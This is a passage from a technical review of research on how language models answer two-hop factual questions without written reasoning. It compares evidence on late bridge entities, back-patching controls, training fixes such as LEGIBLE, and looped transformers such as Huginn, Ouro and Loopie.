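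Copying a block of layers may help recall more than adding new, untrained layers, because it places a second copy of every fact in the block higher up in the model, where the storage argument implies that a standard transformer often lacks one. Unlike in a looped model, however, further training can change the two copies separately. That training would do little to preserve the upper copy of facts that seldom serve as a second hop.

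## The case that depth is not the main fault

Back attention, feedback, looping and added layers are all based on the idea that a model works through a question one hop at a time, from lower layers to higher ones, and often reaches the second hop too late. Some researchers doubt this and think the main fault lies in what training teaches a model to do with a fact. They have found answers inside a model at lower layers than the bridge entity, and they have seen models fail to combine two facts even after training put the facts in the right order of layers.

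### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested Llama 3 8B and the older GPT-J 6B on MQuAKE questions with two, three and four hops. They kept the questions for which a model got both the whole chain and each hop right, 1,214 for Llama 3 and 408 for GPT-J. Like Biran and colleagues, they used Patchscopes to find the first layer at which each entity appears. If a model reasons one hop at a time, the first bridge entity should appear at the starting entity ("Imagine") in an earlier layer than the final answer does at the last word. The table shows the results for Llama 3.

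| Hops | First bridge entity, mean layer | Final answer, mean layer | Questions where both appeared | Answer appeared first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 258 | 37% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 185 | 46% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 116 | 70% |

The expected order still holds on average for two-hop questions, which agrees with Biran's results, but it reverses for four-hop questions. In GPT-J, the first bridge entity came before the answer on average at every length, though the answer sometimes came before later bridge entities.

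Some of these early answers may be accidents. When Patchscopes describes a state from a low layer, it can produce common names, such as those of countries and cities, almost at random, and a single chance match is enough to set the "first" layer. Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after discarding the 90% of descriptions least similar to the question. The four-hop answer still came first in Llama 3, but its lead shrank to 0.2 of a layer with one version of the filter. A stricter check would count how often a wrong answer of the same kind, such as another country, appears just as early.

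The MQuAKE questions also allow shortcuts. Unlike Biran and colleagues, Liu and colleagues kept questions that a model could answer with part of the question missing. Among the questions whose single facts it knew, Llama 3 8B correctly answered 41% of the three-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop questions. Detkov and colleagues tested much larger models on chains without direct links between distant entities, and those models got 12% or less right when they had to recall four facts. Llama 3 probably answered many of the MQuAKE questions without following the chain. That would explain why the answer appears so early, but we can learn little from these results about questions that a model can only answer by taking each hop.

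To see whether an early answer influences the output, Liu and colleagues added noise to the starting entity, saved the resulting hidden states, and inserted them one at a time into a run without noise. A larger drop in the right answer's probability meant the model depended more on that state. In GPT-J, low-layer states at the last few words mattered more than those at the starting entity, and their influence grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the last words mattered much less than the starting entity, so the stronger model seems to rely less on the early answer.

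Their own account has two stages. The lower layers recall many facts at once, some more strongly than others, and attention in the upper layers then extracts whatever fits the question. Recall takes place at every word and draws on all the words before it, so the last word can bring up a likely answer before the model has worked out who the bridge entities are. The probability of an answer is a sum over the possible routes to it:

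P(answer) = Σ P(route) · P(answer | route)

In Liu and colleagues' account, one route to the answer goes hop by hop and another goes there directly. A model fails when it recalls the later facts too weakly or when its upper layers don't extract the answer strongly enough. The later entities appeared less often in the cases the model got wrong, as the account predicts. But the account is hard to refute because it would fit almost any order in which the entities appeared. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the role they give to early recall is still a hypothesis.

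### What a successful back-patch proves

The best evidence for the depth diagnosis is back-patching. But in a 32-layer model, Biran and colleagues had 496 pairs of layers to try on each question, and one success was enough. Suppose that each pair had a one in a thousand chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others. The share of questions repaired would then be

1 − (1 − 0.001)^496 ≈ 39%

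The actual figures for LLaMA 2 7B were 41% and 42%. Neighbouring pairs tend to give similar results, so they are not independent, and lucky successes would have to be more common than one in a thousand to reach these figures, though still not very common. The models knew both facts, and the right answer often scored close to the wrong one, so a disturbance that happened to weaken the wrong answer could be enough to make the model give the right one.

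One way to rule this out is to patch in a random vector of the same length. If it repaired as many questions as the later state does, the content of the later state would not matter. *Hopping Too Late* does not describe such a test in its main text. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) uses this kind of control for a related method, which copies states from a run with written reasoning into a run without it. It rotates patches that worked step by step towards a random direction.

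Patching questions that the model already gets right would show how much damage the method does. Biran and colleagues did this and reported a success rate of 100%, but they again counted a question as a success if just one pair worked. At least one of the 496 patches is likely to leave a right answer unchanged, so this result is almost no evidence of what a particular pair would do.

Fixing the pair of layers in advance would remove the advantage of having so many tries. *Auto-Patching* (2025) always copied from layer 15 to layer 8 on 1,024 MuSiQue questions, but it tried the patch at every position, or about 24 tries per question. A full control would also fix the position. It would choose the layers and the position on one set of questions, then count repairs and new errors on another.

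Back-patching also gives the model more computation, which could help for reasons unrelated to a late bridge entity. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) tested this in models that process both images and text. Back-patching the image states was meant to make them more like word representations, so the researchers also back-patched equivalent text prompts, where only the added computation could help. In most settings, the image patches brought larger gains than the text patches at most layer pairs. Factual recall was an exception in two models, where the gains were minimal and the text patches did better at more than half the pairs.

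A similar control for two-hop questions would use single facts that a model gets right in one wording and wrong in another. These questions have no bridge entity, so finding one too late can't cause the errors. If back-patching repaired as many of these errors as two-hop errors, the two-hop results would be much weaker evidence. No one seems to have published this test.

Even with good controls, a repair would have more than one explanation. A state copied downwards passes through more layers, and those layers may also store facts that the upper layers lack. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that the copying strengthens recall of the answer in the lower layers. The location of the successful patches doesn't clearly favour the late-bridge explanation either. In LLaMA 2 13B, successful patches at "Imagine" mostly copied states from the lower layers. Biran and colleagues take this to mean that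 the patch gave the model a better chance at the first hop, which is different from making use of a result that came too late.

### Teaching a model two new facts

*The Two-Hop Curse* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) used 693 invented chains of two facts to control which facts a model had seen together. In one chain, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the two facts from separate documents, with each fact worded in 30 ways. For 450 of the chains, the training data also contained a two-hop question such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. The other 243 chains were used for testing.

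All four models learned the single facts and could usually combine them in writing. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the team could also check the probability assigned to the right city, which was about the same as for a random city from the test. A model that had partly worked out the answer should have given the right city at least a slightly higher probability.

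One remedy that follows from the storage argument is to put the first-hop facts in lower layers and the second-hop facts in higher ones. The team trained models to store the facts in this order, but the models still couldn't combine them. This is direct evidence that having the facts in the right layers isn't enough. Timing could still matter, because a fact stored in a low layer might produce a result that the higher layers can't use.

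The team also added a term to the training objective that rewarded the models for forming the bridge entity inside their layers, either as the word they would output or as that word's input embedding. The models learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, where detection of the bridge entity was barely better than chance. Two-hop accuracy did not improve. Because the first hop didn't generalize, the experiment can't show whether the models would have used the bridge entity if they had formed it.

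In 2024, Balesni and colleagues concluded that language models lack a general ability to do latent two-hop reasoning, and suggested that the limitation might be fundamental. They changed this conclusion in the 2025 revision, *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning*, after adding an experiment in which only the first fact was new. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B which programming language an invented person likes best, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. No earlier text could have linked the invented person to the answer, so the model must have combined the facts.

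The model also recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have scored about 64% if it had combined them perfectly. The revised conclusion is that models can do latent two-hop reasoning, but unreliably, and that an artificial experiment can make them look less capable than they are.

The team suspects a mismatch between Hay as the answer to a question about Russ and Hay as the subject of a question about Hay's birth. But real entities also appear in both roles, and the team says in the discussion section of *Lessons from studying two hop latent reasoning* that it has no good explanation for why they cause less trouble. One guess is that an entity has to occur in many facts, in both roles.

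### Changing the training instead of the architecture

If the form of the bridge entity is the problem, better training might solve it in an ordinary transformer. One small change is adding training examples that link an entity to itself, which teach the model that Hay as an answer and Hay as a subject are the same. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* reports that these examples are enough for small models to combine facts that never appeared in a two-hop training example. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, two-hop reasoning fails without them because the two forms of the entity stay nearly unrelated. The practical gain may be smaller than these results suggest, because models in the experiments often used the extra examples to learn a shortcut from the first entity to the answer.

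Another option is to present related facts together, and Balesni's models answered some two-hop questions when both facts came from the same document. Part of this success may come from simple association, since Russ and Showing then occur in the same text. The results also varied a lot by chance. In a version with unrelated chains in the same document, accuracy was about 5%, but a reader who repeated the experiment got about 25% in one run.

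*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* has the most detailed comparison of training methods. Each test changes a fact in a trained model, for example to make someone a citizen of Japan. The question then requires a fact the model had already learned about the new entity, such as Japan's head of state. The table shows percent accuracy on 213 such questions.

| Training on the new fact | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
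|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model and original facts) | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| The fact in several wordings | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Plus reasoning exercises written by another model | 27 | 34 | 31 |
| Plus two-hop questions written by the model itself | 34 | 38 | 38 |
| Plus supervision towards the output word | 29 | 26 | 30 |
| Plus supervision towards the input embedding | 26 | 15 | 20 |
| Plus supervision towards the state of a model reading the name (LEGIBLE) | 71 | 62 | 63 |

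Reasoning exercises barely helped with these questions. They did help with questions whose answer was the newly taught entity itself, but those don't require the model to use that entity for a second hop. The two supervision methods that Balesni and colleagues had tried failed again.

LEGIBLE, the method that worked, differs mainly in its target. The original model first reads a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan", which gives the hidden state it has when it reads the name. Training then pulls the state at "the country of citizenship of" this person towards it, at the layer where the second hop finishes reading the bridge entity:

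loss = ‖h(description) − h(name)‖² / ‖h(name)‖²

In Qwen2.5, this distance was 0.70 before training and 0.79 after plain fine-tuning, so learning to state the new fact did not bring the description closer to Japan. LEGIBLE reduced the distance to 0.16. Another term keeps the states for other people close to what they were.

An intervention that needs no training confirms that the content of the state matters. In the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, putting the right state at the bridge position raised accuracy from 21–28% to 54–55%, while the state of the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. This kind of control is missing for back-patching. The intervention also added no layers to the computation, so the wrong form of the bridge entity must cause a large share of the errors on newly taught facts.

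The method is still far from a general remedy. It trains a separate add-on for each change, and it made the model less accurate on facts about other people. Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of the related facts it originally had right, compared with 42% after plain fine-tuning. Correcting the bridge entity also helped less with facts from ordinary pretraining, where it raised the unchanged Qwen2.5's accuracy from 51% to 68%. Not knowing the second fact can explain only part of the remaining errors, because the models knew 86% to 91% of those facts.

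### Why depth may still matter

The same experiments support the depth diagnosis. When the researcher inserted the right bridge entity into two unchanged models, it helped only at fairly low layers, such as layers 2 to 10 of 28 in Qwen2.5. Accuracy then rose from 3–6% to 20–26%, not far below the 22–34% they reached when the question named the entity. A bridge entity in the right form can therefore still appear too late to help. It is less clear how often this happens without such an intervention, since Biran and colleagues usually found the bridge entity in the lower third of the layers.

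Supporters of the storage argument can also explain much of what Balesni and colleagues found. A real fact, such as who created a programming language, may well have been a second hop in pretraining text, so the model may already store a copy in its upper layers. The model has no such copy of an invented fact about Hay unless training combines that fact with another. The small model that Zhang and colleagues trained showed the same contrast between new first facts and new second facts.

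*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports this with measurements of how much models can store, which suggest that a model has to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions directly, but only once if it can write down the intermediate step. In the discussion of Balesni's results, a researcher who had worked on these measurements noted a difference that was still unexplained. In their experiments, the first fact also had to appear in some two-hop question during training, whereas Llama 3 could use a new first fact that it had only seen alone.

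The failed attempt to order facts by layer is harder for this side to explain. The best answer is Zhang and colleagues' finding that upper layers trained on single facts mostly learn to turn an answer into output. A copy of a fact in the upper layers would then be useful only if training had taught those layers to look up the fact from a hidden state. The storage argument therefore also depends on the form of the bridge entity. Looping doesn't remove that dependence, since the looped models of Fu and colleagues often failed on unfamiliar bridge entities until the team corrected the state between the loops.

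Training data could in principle supply both the second copy and the right form, but experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that the amount needed may be impractical. Ordinary text seems to provide little of this training. *Physics of Language Models* found that pretrained models remained unreliable on two-hop questions with other wordings and with several mixtures of attention and recurrent layers. Those recurrent layers carry information along the text and don't run the model's layers again, so the result isn't evidence against looping.

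In LEGIBLE's tests, the second fact always came from pretraining, where the model may have learned to use it at several depths. A harder test would teach both facts from scratch to an ordinary transformer and a looped one, with the bridge entity in the right form. If the ordinary model could combine the facts, the form of the bridge entity would be the main problem. If only the looped model could, the ordinary one would also need a second copy of the fact.

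## Repeated layers against distinct layers at equal cost

In the experiments with invented facts, four layers run twice learned to combine facts that a standard eight-layer model never could, with the same amount of computation. A real language model also has to store a vast amount of knowledge, which affects the choice between repeated and distinct layers. A developer with enough computation to run 24 layers per token can build 24 different ones, or build 12 and run them twice. Researchers disagree about whether repeated layers offer anything that distinct ones don't, partly because they define a fair comparison differently.

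### What counts as equal

A looped model that runs a block of 12 layers twice can be compared with a standard model in two ways. In an equal-parameter comparison, the standard model has 12 layers and runs them once. The looped model then does twice as much computation per token, so it should do better. In an equal-computation comparison, the standard model has 24 distinct layers. Both models run 24 layers per token, but the standard model has twice as many layer parameters in which to store what it learns.

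Equal data means that both models train on the same number of tokens. Researchers usually combine this condition with one of the other two. Combining it with equal parameters favours the looped model, because the unlooped 12-layer model could train on twice as much text with the same computation. Some researchers therefore keep the parameters and the total training computation equal and let the amount of text vary.

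Whether a looped model comes out ahead can depend on which model it is compared with. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) trained all three of these models on 250 billion tokens of general text. The looped model reached a perplexity of 7.90, better than the 8.16 of 12 layers run once but worse than the 7.40 of 24 distinct layers.

### Better reasoning with worse prediction

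Saunshi and colleagues also tested the models on 19 tasks in four groups. The table gives each group's average accuracy in percent. The 24-layer model has a billion parameters, and the others have fewer.

| Model | Perplexity | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, run once | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
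| 12 layers, run twice | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 8 layers, run 3 times | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
| 6 layers, run 4 times | 8.42 | 8.2 | 28.7 | 29.8 | 56.1 |
| 4 layers, run 6 times | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |
| 24 distinct layers | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |

Saunshi and colleagues conclude that looping favours reasoning over memorization. The model with 12 looped layers fits this well, since it beat the 24-layer model on both word problems and reasoning primitives despite its worse perplexity. The other looped models support only part of the claim, since they all beat the 24-layer model on reasoning primitives, but on word problems one was barely ahead and two were behind. All the looped models did worse on questions about a given text, which also require some reasoning.

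The reasoning primitives are short puzzles about variables. A model might read that a is 1, b is 2, c equals a and d equals b, and then have to give the value of d. This resembles a two-hop question, but both facts are in the prompt, so it doesn't test recall.

The benefit may not require shared parameters. The team also trained 24 distinct layers with a penalty that pushed successive four-layer blocks towards similar parameters. With the stronger of two penalties, this model had a perplexity of 7.38 and scored 36.4% on word problems and 57.2% on reasoning primitives, so it improved on reasoning without getting worse at predicting text. With the weaker penalty, it scored 42.5% on the primitives, five points below the ordinary model, so differences of a few points on these puzzles are weak evidence.

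Looping did best on tasks that require almost no stored knowledge. A single layer run 12 times learned to add 32 three-digit numbers with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 100% for 12 distinct layers and 0% for one layer run once. Addition takes many steps but only one procedure, so the extra parameters of distinct layers help little.

### What one more loop is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the cost of sharing parameters. They trained 116 models that all run 20 layers per token: two opening layers, 16 in the middle and two closing ones. The standard models had 16 distinct middle layers. The looped models had eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. The team then fitted a formula to the models' prediction errors, in which a looped model counts as having this many parameters:

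N(effective) = N(once) + r^φ · N(shared)

N(once) is the number of parameters in the opening and closing layers, N(shared) is the number in the repeated block, and r is the number of loops. Each loop would be worth as much as a new block if φ were 1, and would add nothing if φ were 0.

The measured exponent was 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Running a block twice therefore multiplies its value by 2^0.46, or about 1.38. By this estimate, 12 layers run twice are worth about 16.5 distinct layers but take as much compute to run as 24. In the team's own example, a looped model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text as well as a standard model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

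At all six training budgets, the best looped model predicted text worse than the best standard one, and the gap widened as the number of loops increased. The gap was similar in size for a pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest budget.

The value of a loop also depends on the training method and the design. Developers often save computation by adjusting the parameters using only the last few loops, which lowered φ to 0.38. Hyperconnections, which carry two parallel streams of hidden states from loop to loop, raised φ to 0.65. With them, some models with two loops matched or beat the standard models, although the standard models didn't have the extra streams.

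Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and standard models on word problems and reasoning primitives. This doesn't refute Saunshi's result, because Saunshi's billion-parameter model was trained on different text and with roughly four times the computation of Schwethelm's largest models. But the reasoning advantage appeared in one set of models and not the other, so it isn't yet established as a dependable property of looping.

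### When parameters are limited

Looping looks better when a model can't have more parameters, for example because it has to fit into a small device's memory. *Parcae* (Prairie, Novack and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard model with one that ran the middle third of its layers eight times. Both had the same number of parameters and the same training text. The looped model scored higher on Core, a collection of general benchmarks, at all four sizes. With 1.3 billion parameters, it scored 28.44 and the standard model scored 25.45.

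A looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.07, almost as much as the standard model with 1.3 billion. Looping saves memory but not computation. The looped model runs its middle third eight times and the rest once, so each token goes through about 3.3 times as many layers as in a single pass, while the larger standard model has only 1.7 times as many parameters as the looped one.

The team also fixed both the parameters and the training computation, so each added loop meant training on less text. As the computation budget grew, the best mix contained more loops and more text, and it always predicted text better than a model without loops. The looped model did not always have the higher Core score, however. With 140 million parameters, it scored 9.0 at one of the smaller budgets, compared with 10.5 for the model without loops. At a budget 32 times as large, it scored 16.2, compared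 with 15.0.

One likely reason is that the small model had little left to gain from more text. At the largest budget, a model with 140 million parameters and no loops would train on roughly 75 billion tokens, over 500 per parameter. Another loop may then be a better use of computation than more text. But this comparison excludes the usual alternative, a larger model.

### When parameters are cheap

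In most of the models above, adding parameters also adds computation. This is less true of mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts. Each token uses only a few of them, so adding experts gives the model more storage for little extra computation. A looped model can recover with them the parameters it gives up by repeating layers.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, describes a test of this idea from September 2026, called *SMELT*. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the hidden states narrower to offset the added computation, and then added experts until the parameter count matched that of the standard model. They also kept the KV cache at a similar size. They estimated from fitted curves for models with up to 54 billion parameters that looping needs 6.8% to 18% less training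 computation to predict text equally well.

Raschka concludes that looping is worth its computation, which seems right for these mixture-of-experts models. This doesn't contradict Schwethelm's finding, because the looped models in that study had no experts to add, so they had fewer parameters than the models they were compared with.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop the Loopies!*, make a similar claim for Loopie, a mixture-of-experts model with 20 billion parameters, two billion of them used per token. They compared it with a standard model with 30 billion parameters, three billion of them used per token, and trained both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, moved ahead after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead on the average of eight general benchmarks.

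This comparison matched training time, not computation. Loopie has 27 layers run twice, and its rival has 48 layers run once. Loopie's layers are also wider, at 2,304 numbers per hidden state instead of 2,048. Since the work in a layer grows with the square of the width, the ratio is about

(27 × 2 × 2304²) / (48 × 2048²) ≈ 1.42

So Loopie did about 42% more computation per token. It took no longer to train because storing fewer layers meant keeping fewer intermediate results in memory. This left room to process twice as many texts at a time, which used the chips more efficiently. That is an advantage for a developer who pays by the hour, but it is only weak evidence on whether repeated layers do better than distinct ones with the same computation.

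Loopie also repeats its layers in an unusual order. If a model runs three layers twice, the usual order is 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, but Loopie runs them as 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Gao and colleagues found that Loopie's order gave better benchmark scores after about 1.2 trillion training tokens, and it is easier to spread over many chips.

For two-hop recall, however, this order loses the main appeal of looping. Suppose again that layer 6 contains the fact about Lennon's marriage and that the model identifies Lennon at layer 9. In the usual order, layer 6 runs again after layer 9, but in Loopie both runs of layer 6 come before it. Loopie's higher scores therefore can't come from making an early fact available again after the first hop.

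### The larger looped language models

Loopie is one of several looped models that developers have trained on large amounts of ordinary text.

| Model | Parameters | Layers and loops | Layers run per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 2 opening, 4 run 32 times, 2 closing | 132 | 0.8 trillion |
| Ouro, smaller | 1.4 billion | 24 run 4 times | 96 | 7.7 trillion |
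| Ouro, larger | 2.6 billion | 48 run 4 times | 192 | 7.7 trillion |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 3 billion | 22 run twice | 44 | 28 trillion |
| Loopie, larger | 20 billion | 27 run twice | 54 | 3.5 to 4.3 trillion |

Loopie has a range because the paper gives two different figures for the first stage of training. The range leaves out a further two trillion tokens of instructions and worked solutions.

Huginn was trained with a randomly varying number of loops, so its users can choose how many to run. According to Raschka, its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, mostly levels off after about eight loops, while school mathematics and programming benefit from more. Gao and colleagues argue that Huginn at 32 loops should be compared with a model of 112 billion parameters, which is Huginn's 3.5 billion times 32. That figure is too high, because only the middle four layers repeat. Huginn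 runs 132 layers at 32 loops and eight at one loop, so the work grows 16.5 times, and a comparable model would have less than 60 billion parameters. Even so, Huginn uses a great deal of computation for its size.

Ouro is the main evidence that a small looped model can compete with larger ones. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro with Qwen3 4B, which is nearly three times as large. Ouro scored 78.9% on the mathematics test GSM8K, against 72.9% for Qwen3. On MMLU, which tests knowledge of many subjects, Ouro scored 67.4% and Qwen3 73.2%. The larger version of Ouro scored higher than Qwen3 8B on several reasoning tests but lower on MMLU.

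The pattern resembles Saunshi's, but looping is only one of many differences between these models. Ouro's later training stages concentrated on mathematics, programming and worked solutions, which could produce the same pattern. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as Ouro. The smaller Ouro model runs its layers four times, so it does more computation per token than the 4-billion-parameter model it is compared with.

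The Nanbeige LLM Lab's report on its own model, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), has the same limitation. The untuned model scored 92.7% on GSM8K, while an earlier model of the same size without loops scored 85.9%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was 17 points. But the lab also gave the new model more and better training data, so the scores don't show how much the second pass contributed.

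### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues ran separate, controlled experiments to find out where Ouro's advantage comes from. Looped and standard models could both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter, so running layers again did not increase how much a model could store. It did improve performance on tasks that require combining facts, including multi-hop questions. *Beyond Parameters*, another 2025 study, reached a similar conclusion about storage and found that reusing layers helped with multi-step mathematics.

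By this measure, 24 distinct layers can store about twice as much as 12 layers run twice. Saunshi's results are consistent with this, as the models with distinct layers answered 11.2% of questions correctly from memory and those with repeated layers 9.3%. The advantage could disappear for two-hop questions if, as the storage argument implies, a standard model has to keep second copies of its facts. If it stored every fact twice, its 24 layers would contain no more different facts than the 12 repeated ones.

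However, a standard model doesn't have to store every fact twice. Most questions people ask may need only one copy, which would leave the extra capacity free for other facts. A looped model can therefore do worse on general benchmarks but better on two-hop recall, and neither result can be predicted from the other.

The controlled studies with invented facts still provide the clearest comparisons for latent two-hop recall. The multi-hop experiments by Zhu and colleagues are also directly relevant. Mu and Wang's test of the finished Ouro models is less directly relevant because they supplied the facts in the prompt and did not compare Ouro with a model that has distinct layers.

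The comparisons by Saunshi, Prairie and Gao used general benchmarks, and *SMELT* measured only how well a model predicts text. On mathematics tests, a looped model can also write out its steps, as Raschka points out about Huginn, and looping then adds computation to every word of the solution. A high score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do before it writes anything. This literature still lacks a direct test, which would train a looped and a standard language model on the same ordinary text with equal computation, then ask both for immediate answers to two-hop questions that exclude shortcuts.

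### Adding loops to a finished model

Training a looped model from scratch takes a lot of compute, so some developers use retrofitted recurrence: they take a standard pretrained model, modify it to run some of its layers repeatedly, and train it further. This would also be a good way to compare looped and standard models, because both could start from the same pretrained model.

The Nanbeige lab tried both routes and found that training from scratch worked significantly better. It attributes this to a model needing all of pretraining to adapt its hidden states to repeated use. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that a second loop often can't use a state that differs from the words the layers normally receive. But *Nanbeige4.2-3B* doesn't report scores for either route or how much further training the converted model received.

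Conversion can still be useful to a developer who wants to improve only one ability of a finished model. Jin and colleagues, for example, improved Qwen3 8B on long programs by repeating some of its middle layers.

### Why loop counts have stayed low

The newest large models run their layers only twice, partly because each further run of a block adds less but still uses as much computation as a new block. With Schwethelm's value of 0.46, the second run adds 38% of what a new block would add, the third and fourth about 26% each, and the fifth to eighth about 18% each.

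Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared models that loop two or more times with models that store a matching number of layers. They chose two loops because that gave the largest benefit. The Nanbeige lab reports that a third pass improved the model only marginally and made training less stable and considerably slower.

Looping also takes up more memory while a model is in use, because each pass through the layers normally stores its own entries in the KV cache. Nanbeige's developers halved the cache by letting both passes share it, but the model then gained less from looping, so they went back to separate caches. The extra memory is noticeable on small computers, where a model with few parameters should be attractive. *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (Halloran, 2026) found that the second pass effectively doubled the peak memory needed for attention. Processing the prompt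 in pieces allowed texts 2.7 times as long on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory.

Training can also become unstable. Zhu and colleagues began training Ouro with eight loops, but the prediction error repeatedly jumped, so they cut the number to four. They suspect that small disturbances grow with each loop the training signal passes through.

Prairie and colleagues traced a similar problem to the way a looped model carries its state forward. They write each loop as

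h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·e + R(h(t), e)

Here h(t) is the hidden state after t loops, and e is the output of the opening layers. The matrix A determines how much of the old state the model keeps, B determines how much of e it adds, and R is the remaining contribution of the attention and feed-forward layers. If we ignore R, each loop multiplies the old state by A. If A multiplies part of the state by 1.5, that part is about 26 times as large after eight loops.

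Designs like Huginn's let the model learn A freely. In the team's experiments, the runs that failed had learned a matrix with a growth factor of 1 or more, while those that succeeded had stayed below 1. *Parcae* therefore uses a separate factor for each number in the hidden state:

A = exp(−Δ·exp(a))

The model learns a and the step size Δ. For any positive Δ, the result lies between 0 and 1, so this part of the update can't make the state grow. The new design trained successfully at all five learning rates tested, the highest of which was five times the lowest, while the original succeeded only at the lowest. The formula leaves out R, which could in principle also cause growth, but the experiments suggest that A was the main cause.

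Even with the stability problem solved, when Prairie and colleagues ran their models for up to twice the average number of loops used in training, the gains levelled off near that average. A model trained with eight loops therefore can't simply be run for 16 loops when a question is hard. Kohli and colleagues' small models did follow longer chains when run for more loops than in training, but their task consisted entirely of chains. Prairie's team mostly measured how well their models predicted ordinary text, where an improvement on a few multi-step questions would hardly change the average score.

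Developers are still working on higher loop counts. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) proposes a training recipe for mixture-of-experts models that run their layers more than twice, with experiments on models of about 100 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The largest is less than a tenth the size of Loopie.

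## Whether looped models take the hops in order

The storage argument relies on a looped model finding Lennon in one loop and looking up his wife in a later one. Researchers disagree about whether looped language models do this. The extra loops might instead raise the probability of an answer the model had already guessed, which would help little if it never looked up the second fact.

### What each account predicts

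Suppose a researcher decodes a looped model's hidden states after every loop as it processes "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is". If the loops carry out successive hops, the state at "Imagine" should decode to John Lennon after the first loop, and Yoko Ono should become a leading candidate at "is" only after the second. If the loops refine a guess, Ono should already rank fairly high at "is" after the first loop and rise with each later loop, and Lennon may never appear.

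The difference is harder to see when the block is long. The smaller Ouro model runs 24 layers per loop, which may be enough for both hops. Ono could then appear after the first loop even if the model had identified Lennon a few layers earlier.

In theory, looped models can take steps in order. Saunshi and colleagues proved that for any standard transformer there is a looped one, only slightly deeper, that gives the same output after m loops as the standard one does after m steps of written reasoning. The looped model needs m blank tokens to work in. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a model. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a similar construction and warns that ordinary training scores only the written tokens, not the hidden steps in between, so a model may have trouble learning those steps from pretraining alone.

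In Fu and colleagues' small model, the bridge entity appeared after the first loop and the answer after the second. They trained it almost entirely on single facts and two-hop questions, so the result is weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text.

### Decoding Huginn

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same order in Huginn. They gave it 2,000 arithmetic questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", in which 17 corresponds to the bridge entity. Their instructions and four worked examples made the model answer at once. With 16 loops, each token went through 68 layers, but Huginn got only 19% of the questions right.

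The team decoded the hidden states with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens. The coda lens first runs a state through Huginn's two closing layers, as the model does after its last loop.

The two lenses gave nearly opposite results. With the logit lens, the first three layers of the shared block mostly decoded to numbers, while the fourth gave words such as "unity" and "friendships". With the coda lens, the same fourth-layer state gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2, and the first layer gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". These examples come from the sixteenth loop. Examples from the eighth loop show much the same pattern, but neither lens gave any digits in those from the first. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because its output has to serve both the next loop and the closing layers. A researcher who used one lens on one layer could easily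 conclude that Huginn wasn't doing arithmetic.

Lu and colleagues looked for successive steps in 67 questions that Huginn had answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. In 2 * 3 + 1, for example, a model working in steps would reach 6 before 7. They tracked the rank of both digits among all possible next tokens, using the lens that worked best for each layer. Both digits rose quickly in the first few loops, and the answer generally ranked above the intermediate result. They see little evidence of hidden step-by-step reasoning in this. Around the sixth loop, the order of the two digits reversed on most questions, which they do not explain.

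This result is weak evidence for either account. The team compared the two digits with the word "the", not with a third digit. All four worked examples had single-digit answers, so any digit might rise in the early loops because the model predicts that some digit comes next. The team also decoded only the last token, so it would have missed 17 if Huginn had worked it out at the closing bracket. The standard models that Biran and colleagues studied similarly formed the bridge entity at "Imagine" and not at "is".

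The effect of extra loops on accuracy is clearer. On GSM8K, without written steps, Huginn scored 3.1% with four loops and 4.9% with 32, and using up to 256 loops didn't raise the score further. When it could write out its steps, it scored 25% or 38%, depending on how strictly the answers were marked. Extra loops therefore improved accuracy far less than written steps did, but these scores don't show what the extra loops computed. Lu and colleagues say that their tools may have missed reasoning that is subtle or spread over many parts of the state.

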